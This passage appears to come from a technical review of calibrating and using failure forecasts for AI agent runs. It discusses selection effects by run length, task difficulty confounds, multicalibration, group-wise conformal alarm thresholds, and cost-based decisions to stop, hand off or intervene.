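The step-1 and first-quarter groups contain different runs. The first step of a three-step run is a third of the way through, so it falls in the second quarter. Only the 55 runs with at least four steps have a checkpoint in the first quarter. They succeeded 34.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for all runs. If the agent's average forecast at step 1 was the same 0.49 for these runs as for the rest, the gap (average forecast minus success rate) would be +0.145 in the first quarter, even though it was −0.166 over all runs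 at step 1.

Even the best possible live forecast can fail this test. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard runs, suppose nothing at step 1 reveals which tasks are hard. The best forecast is then 0.6. Grouping the runs by final length makes this forecast look underconfident by 0.3 on the short runs and overconfident by 0.3 on the long ones.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the general point with a weather forecast. A year in advance, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The forecast was far too high for the first city's two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance. The paper argues that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can only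 be identified afterwards.

Grouping checkpoints by share of final length removes selection if every run contributes one checkpoint at each point, because the success rate then stays the same throughout. *Last Step Matters* used this grouping for its web-search agents. Halfway through the run, their mean confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%, which narrowed the gap from 46 to 34 percentage points. This doesn't contradict the growing gaps in Lin and colleagues' results, because no runs drop out here. The halfway value is hard to interpret as overconfidence about the whole run, since the agents were rating how likely the current step was to find something useful.

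A report on a live monitor should therefore use step index, or the share of a known step budget. The share of final length is better for studying how confidence changes within a fixed set of finished runs.

### Task category and difficulty

Errors can cancel between types of task in the same way. The Qwen agent on ALFWorld succeeded in 51.4% of its runs, so a constant forecast of 0.514 would be calibrated when graded by run. But it would be too low by 0.45 on the easiest type of task and too high by 0.38 on the hardest.

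*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) relates this to the hard-easy effect, psychologists' finding that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If confidence falls by less than accuracy as tasks get harder, overconfidence grows, which mostly explains the effect.

In an extreme case from Kaddour and colleagues, a Gemini agent gave itself a 99% chance of success on average before starting a coding task. With forecasts that high, the gap on each task is close to the task's failure rate, or nearly +1 for a task the agent never solves and about zero for one it always solves. Measured across difficulty levels, such an agent's calibration therefore reflects almost nothing but the difficulty of the tasks. Agents were still overconfident after reviewing the finished work. Gemini predicted 77% success against a true rate of 22%, and Claude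 Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

The way researchers define difficulty can make a calibrated score look miscalibrated. Suppose an agent has exactly a 50% chance on every task and always forecasts 0.5. It attempts each task four times, and a researcher labels the tasks with zero or one success "hard". The hard tasks will have an average success rate of 20% by chance alone, so the forecast will look overconfident by 0.3. Using a separate batch of attempts to assign the labels avoids this.

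Human time estimates avoid it too, but they group together tasks that are easy and hard for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, compares human difficulty with the average scores of five models. Of the tasks that take people under 30 minutes, 11.1% were easy for the models and 44.4% were hard. An agent could be underconfident on some of those tasks and overconfident on others, and these errors would offset each other in the group's average gap.

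Splitting the data by several categories at once quickly leaves little in each group. Six task types and five step ranges make 30 groups, and ten confidence bins in each make 300 cells. The 954 HotpotQA checkpoints would average about three per cell.

### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced to protect groups such as loan applicants from biased predictions, requires a forecast to be calibrated in every group on a chosen list. For each group S and each forecast value v, apart from a small share of cases,

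$$\bigl|\,v - P(Y = 1 \mid c = v,\ \text{case in } S)\,\bigr| \le \alpha$$

where c is the forecast and α is the allowed error. The groups can overlap, so one checkpoint can count as "after step 20", "cleaning task" and "cleaning task after step 20". Membership has to be computable from the information available when the forecast is made. Step index, task type and step budget therefore qualify, but final length doesn't.

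The standard algorithm starts from an existing forecast and corrects it:

1. Compare the forecast with the success rate for every combination of group and forecast value.
2. Find the combination with the largest squared gap, weighted by its share of the data.
3. Replace the forecast there with the observed success rate.
4. Repeat until all the remaining errors are small enough.

In the opening example, this changes the early forecasts from 0.6 to 0.8 and the late ones from 0.6 to 0.4. Each correction lowers the Brier score by the group's share times its squared gap, here 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so the two corrections together lower it from 0.24 to 0.20. Correcting one group can disturb the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm has to repeat. It eventually stops because each correction lowers the Brier score, which can't drop below zero.

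Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated forecast always exists and that an algorithm can learn it from a sample of outcomes. Their bound on the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data unless the new groups are small. If the smallest group makes up a share γ of the data, the bound grows as γ to the power −3/2, so making that group ten times rarer raises the bound about 32-fold. Late steps are one of these small groups. Checkpoints from the same run share an outcome, so a few long runs can't supply the missing data.

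The paper also proves that a multicalibrated forecast loses little accuracy, with a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best forecast in a comparison set. With α = 0.01, this bound allows an increase of up to 0.06 in the worst case, which would be substantial next to the Brier scores of about 0.2 seen on HotpotQA.

A forecast can be multicalibrated by task and step without containing any information about the current attempt. For example, a forecast equal to the success rate for each combination of task and step is perfectly calibrated in all those groups. But it gives every attempt at the same task and step the same number, so its depth-matched AUROC is 0.5. A forecast needs information about how the run is going to do better.

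Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, try this for single answers by adding groups based on the model's written reasoning. They looked at computer-security answers that had received forecasts between 70% and 80% from a predictor already calibrated by topic. The mean forecast was 76.1%, and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But only 50.0% were correct among answers where the model had considered several plausible options, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the mean forecasts for the two sets were almost identical.

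Adding the reasoning groups lowered the Brier score by between 4.5% and 15.0% on four question sets, compared with calibrating by topic alone. Some of this gain may come from difficulty, since a model probably weighs more options on hard questions. The equivalent groups for an agent might be runs that have repeated a command or received an error message. Lin and colleagues list multicalibration for agent trajectories as an open problem, and Fedorova and colleagues' experiments include no agent runs.

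### A separate alarm threshold for each group

Conformal prediction turns a score into a set of possible outcomes that is guaranteed to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For monitoring agents, the same idea can set an alarm threshold with a limit on false alarms.

To keep the false-alarm rate at or below α, we can sort the failure scores of n past successful runs from low to high and use the score at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold. With 19 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 18th score. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and it sets off the alarm only if it lands in the top two, so the false-alarm rate is 10%. This requires the new run to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely.

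The 10% is again an average, and the rate can differ greatly between hard and easy tasks. If one success in five comes from a hard task, the alarm could go off for half of the successes on hard tasks and none of those on easy tasks.

Mondrian conformal prediction solves this by setting a separate threshold for each group. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the general form, which assigns every case to exactly one group and compares a new case only with earlier cases in its group, so that the guarantee holds within each group. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) traces the method to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003 and notes that the guarantee holds for finite samples but that the groups can't overlap, unlike those in multicalibration. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups. Someone still has to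 choose which groups matter, because no method can give a useful guarantee for every possible group without assumptions about the data (*Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, 2023).

*pintervals* (2026), a paper on software for prediction intervals, emphasizes that each group also needs enough data. For a 10% false-alarm rate, the formula needs at least nine successful runs per group. With fewer, the formula gives a position past the end of the list, so the alarm can never go off. Only two of the HotpotQA runs that reached step 6 succeeded, so step 6 couldn't have a threshold of its own.

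Even if the error rate is limited at each step, the chance of at least one error over the whole run can be much higher. If an alarm has a 10% chance of going off by mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, 65% of successful ten-step runs will have at least one false alarm. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) therefore counts a run as covered only if the prediction set contains the true answer at every step. This can't be checked in deployment, where the true answers aren't available. The only observable rate is how often the agent escalates to a person, for example because a set contains more than one answer, and that rate can be quite different from the error rate.

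Researchers who monitor robots use an alarm threshold that changes over the run. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrate this threshold on the score curves of successful runs, so a score at step 30 isn't judged by the standard for step 2. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* acknowledges that the false-alarm guarantee holds only approximately on new kinds of task, because those runs aren't exchangeable with the ones used for calibration. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the alarm detects failures, since an alarm that went off at random in 10% of runs would satisfy a 10% limit on false alarms.

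*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) applies the Mondrian method to predicting AI agents' overall quality ratings, rather than the outcomes of runs. The ratings combine benchmark results with measures such as popularity and online sentiment. With one threshold for all 50 agents, intervals meant to contain the future rating 80% of the time did so only 64.6% of the time for the 15 most volatile agents. Separate thresholds for stable and volatile agents raised this to 80.4%, but made the intervals for the volatile agents 22% wider. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the reported averages are inconsistent. If the 35 stable agents had 80% coverage and the volatile ones 64.6%, the average under a single threshold would be about 75%, but the paper reports 80.4%.

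## When is detecting a hard task or a long run useful in itself?

A score that flags runs likely to fail can be useful to an operator who wants fewer failures, whether it tracks task difficulty, step count or the agent's own mistakes.

This objection is correct for some decisions. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds 90% of the time on ten easy tasks and 10% of the time on ten hard ones. If it attempts each task once, its expected success rate is 0.5. If the operator gives the hard tasks to a person, the agent's expected success rate on the rest is 0.9, and the operator needs only a category label to do this. On average, using the label diverts nine of the ten failures and one of the ten successes. A perfect monitor would divert every failure and no successes, but the operator would first have to pay for runs on the hard tasks.

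The same label is useless for other decisions, so the right way to grade a score depends on what the operator will do with it.

| Decision | What the score has to get right | How to grade it | Is a task label enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks to give to a person | The order of tasks | Ranking between tasks | Often |
| Which of several attempts to keep | The order of attempts at one task | Within-task AUROC | No |
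| Whether to abandon a run | The chance of success from this step | Calibration at each step, cost saved | Sometimes |
| Whether to restart, correct or hand over a run | The gain over letting it continue | Success and cost of the whole policy | Sometimes |

### Choosing tasks

Pooled AUROC is a reasonable measure for assigning tasks, because nearly all of its pairs compare runs of different tasks. Its main weakness here is that it ignores how well the person would do. In learning to defer, which Lin and colleagues describe, the system hands a case to an expert when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. Suppose a person would raise the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.99 on an easy task and from 0.10 to 0.15 on a hard one. An hour of their time then helps more on the easy task, even though the agent is far more likely to fail the hard one.

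Knowing a task's difficulty also helps divide a compute budget among tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tested this by replaying recorded attempts at 500 coding tasks. One policy, Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each task. It draws a random rate from each range, divides it by the task's average token use, and attempts the task with the highest result. It then updates that task's range, and drops the task once it is solved.

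With a budget of 2 million tokens, an agent built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 53 tasks when it took tasks in turn and 162 with Thompson sampling. A fixed ranking based on another model's success rates solved slightly more, 167, and perfect knowledge of the success rates gave 173. None of these policies used information from a run in progress. All except taking tasks in turn used each task's average token use, computed from the full set of recordings, which an operator wouldn't have for new tasks. Counting solved tasks also favors easy ones, so the result matters less to someone who needs a particular hard bug fixed.

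Other models' success rates can be a poor guide to a task's difficulty. In a different collection of coding runs, starting with those rates led to 46.1 solved tasks on average, compared with 52.5 when starting with no information about difficulty.

A simple baseline may therefore be enough for triage. If so, the operator should use the baseline itself and call it a difficulty estimate. If it is called a run monitor, people may use it to choose between attempts, where it can't help. Before adopting a more elaborate score, the operator should check that it adds information beyond task category and step count. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* describes the same comparison for new medical markers.

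Trajectory length can also be a good baseline that takes little compute. But Althoubi found that it transfers poorly between settings, so an operator would need to refit the baseline for each new agent or kind of task.

### Choosing between attempts

Now suppose the agent makes two independent attempts at every task and the operator keeps one. A category label gives both attempts the same score, so the operator picks at random and the success rate stays at 0.5. With perfect knowledge of the runs, the operator fails only when both attempts fail. The success rate is then 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 on easy tasks and 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 on hard ones, or 0.59 on average.

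Real scores fall in between. If the agent's success rate on a task is q and the score's AUROC on that task is A, the kept attempt succeeds with probability

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q)A$$

The first term covers pairs in which both attempts succeed. The second covers pairs with one success and one failure, where selecting by score gives the success with probability A. Their sum averages 0.41 + 0.18A over the twenty tasks, so an AUROC of 0.55 on every task would raise the success rate only from 0.50 to 0.509.

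If each attempt succeeds with probability q, a perfect choice between two attempts raises the success rate by q(1 − q). This gain is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) estimated the gain for HotpotQA in *The Intervention Paradox*. An agent built on Qwen-3-8B answered 57% of the questions correctly, and a perfect choice between two attempts would have raised that to 68%. If every question had the same 57% chance, the gain would have been about 25 points instead of 11. Much of the variation in success was therefore due to differences between questions, which choosing among attempts can't change.

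*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) used a score that works well across questions to choose among answers to the same question. The team trained a linear probe on a model's activations, sampled up to 32 answers per trivia question and kept the one with the highest score. This was about as accurate as a majority vote, and its accuracy was far below the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the samples. Within questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.650 for a Qwen model and 0.637 for a Ministral model, no better than scoring each answer by how often it appeared. The team decided to use the probe to teach models calibrated confidence, not to select answers.

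### Stopping a run

If stopping means giving up on the task, the operator should continue while

$$p\,v > c$$

where p is the chance of success from the current step, v is the value of a success and c is the expected cost of finishing. If a success is worth $20 and finishing will cost $1, the run is worth continuing at any chance above 5%. The forecast has to be calibrated at the current step, because a badly overconfident one may never fall below 5%. Its source doesn't matter. A calibrated forecast based only on task type and step index can justify stopping, although it will stop every attempt at the same task at the same step.

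Detecting difficulty alone can save a lot of compute. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) uses probes of an agent's activations to decide after each of the first few rounds whether to abort. It sets the thresholds jointly so that at least a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded pass every check. This saved up to 60.2% of compute while keeping 90% of successes. Aborting a random 10% of runs at the start would also keep about 90% of successes but save only 10% of compute, so the probes do provide useful information. In the twenty-task example, however, declining every hard task also keeps 90% of successes. It saves 50% of compute if all runs use the same amount, and 75% if hard runs use three times as much. A fair baseline for an early-abort method is therefore to decline hard tasks before the first step.

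*BAGEN* (2026) ends a run as soon as the agent predicts that it can't finish within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Whether the savings justify the lost successes depends on how much a run costs and how much a success is worth. Suppose half of all runs fail, a failed run costs $2, and stopping early saves half of that while lowering the success rate by 3 points. The average saving is $0.50 per run, so stopping early is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $17.

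If the operator would instead restart the same task, knowing that it is hard doesn't help, because a new attempt would face the same difficulty. The operator needs to know that this attempt is going worse than a new one would. Spending the saved tokens on other tasks also requires a good monitor, at least once the operator is already choosing tasks well. In the replays from *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, adding a real monitor to Thompson sampling changed the number of solved tasks by −4.2 to −0.6, with every interval including zero. The monitor without task selection solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than Thompson sampling. On one collection of runs, even a monitor that ranked attempts perfectly after five turns brought no benefit until the budget reached 25 million tokens. At smaller budgets, there were presumably enough promising tasks left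 to use up the tokens.

### When equal risk calls for different actions

A forecast of failure describes what will happen if the agent continues. To decide whether to step in, the operator also needs to know what would happen otherwise. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, define the intervention advantage of an action i, given the history h, as

$$\tau_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h)$$

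where Q is the expected value of the outcome, minus costs. Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure −1, quitting 0, and a handoff to a stronger model costs 0.05. Two runs each have an 80% chance of failing, so continuing is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 in both.

| | Success after a handoff | Value of a handoff | Advantage of a handoff | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 70% | 0.35 | +0.95 | Hand off |
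| Run B | 20% | −0.65 | −0.05 | Quit |

The two runs may differ in whether their mistakes can be undone. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with sending an email to the wrong person. They add that a warning has to come early enough, because asking for help can become less useful as irreversible actions accumulate.

Such cases were common in the ALFWorld experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues. The team rebuilt each game's state partway through a run, then tried continuing, handing over to an expert and quitting from that same point. Where the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Recalibration couldn't separate these two groups of cases, because it changes a score's values without changing their order. One recalibration cut a confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but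 didn't change the quality of the resulting decisions.

The team then trained one predictor of failure and one of how much a handoff would be worth, keeping everything else the same. Regret, the average value lost compared with the best action in each case, was 0.513 for the failure predictor and 0.094 for the handoff predictor.

These comparisons used an idealized expert, but a test with GPT-5.4 as the stronger model gave a similar result. On 300 new games, a controller trained on the outcomes of all three actions handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. Acting on predicted failure led to more handoffs (48%) and fewer successes (37%). But the controller's average value was only 0.030 above that of quitting every game immediately, because failures lowered the value so much. Gains were also smaller elsewhere, and on HotpotQA the interval included zero. Some of the advantage may come from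 the task, since a game can be hard for the small agent and easy for GPT-5.4. A label identifying such games might capture part of the gain.

Vasudev and colleagues show that acting on an accurate warning can do harm. They trained a critic that predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On HotpotQA, this lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5% at best, while an agent built on GLM-4.7 lost between 0 and 4 points. If p is the failure rate without the critic, r the share of those failures that it rescues and d the share of successes that it ruins, the change in the success rate is

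$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

Intervening when a critic predicts failure raises the success rate only if p > d/(r + d), where p is the agent's failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failing runs the critic rescues, and d is the share of successful runs it breaks. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the critic could help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. The agent failed 89% of the time, and the largest significant gain in the full test was 2.8 points.

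Here a developer could use a difficulty label to decide on which tasks to switch the critic on. If r and d were the same for all twenty tasks in the example, the critic would add about 5 points on the hard tasks and lose 49 on the easy ones. Step count was also useful. On HotpotQA, nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps. With a rule that intervened only after step 5, the Qwen agent had a success rate of 53%, compared with 54% with the critic at its best threshold and 57% with no intervention.

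### Adjusting too much

Controlling for run length may hide some of a score's ability to detect mistakes, because mistakes such as getting stuck in a loop can also make runs longer. Task difficulty and the agent's mistakes each affect run length, the chance of failure and the uncertainty score. If there is a step budget, run length also affects the chance of failure, because long runs can exhaust the budget.

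Difficulty is a confounder in this diagram, a common cause of a high score and a failed run. Length is both a mediator and a collider, standard terms given in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). It is a mediator because looping leads to failure partly through length, so holding length fixed blocks part of looping's effect on failure. It is also a collider, a common effect of difficulty and looping, so holding it fixed can create a correlation between them even if they are unrelated in the full data.

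The collider problem can make a real warning sign look reassuring. Suppose half of the runs are on hard tasks, the agent loops in half of its runs regardless of difficulty, and a run is long if the task is hard or the agent loops. The four combinations of difficulty and looping are then equally common.

| | No loop | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Short, 90% succeed | Long, 50% succeed |
| Hard task | Long, 20% succeed | Long, 10% succeed |

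Looping lowers the success rate on both kinds of task. But among long runs, those with a loop succeed 30% of the time and those without one 20%, because every long run without a loop is on a hard task. A loop detector has an AUROC of 0.74 on the easy tasks and 0.60 on the hard ones, but 0.44 among long runs, so an analyst who controlled for length would conclude that it predicts failure worse than chance.

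*Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about mediators in epidemiology. Adjusting for a mediator can make an effect look larger, although researchers often assume it only makes the effect look smaller. In the paper's simulation, more education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 after adjusting for smoking. Education reduced smoking, which causes cancer, so the adjustment removed an effect that had offset most of the increase. Careful testing by an agent could show the same pattern, since it catches bugs but uses up the step budget. Comparing runs of equal length would then exaggerate its benefit. If an agent's loops did harm only by using up the budget, the same comparison would make them look harmless.

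Their analysis concerns causes, and an uncertainty score doesn't cause failure. For prediction alone, no adjustment is right or wrong in itself, so whether to hold length fixed depends on the question:

- **Is the score worth buying?** Include step index in the baseline, because the operator can count steps for free. Use final length only if the decision comes after the run.
- **Does the score detect mistakes in the current attempt?** Compare attempts at the same task at the same step index. Don't match them on final length, which the mistakes may have changed.
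- **Does the formula respond to length itself?** Change the length and nothing else, as *U-Space* did by padding a model's reasoning. Comparing existing texts of similar length is weaker evidence, because they can still differ in other ways.

Some differences in length have nothing to do with difficulty or mistakes. One agent may put five shell commands in a single step where another takes five steps. If the number of commands per step doesn't affect success, adjusting for it removes only noise.
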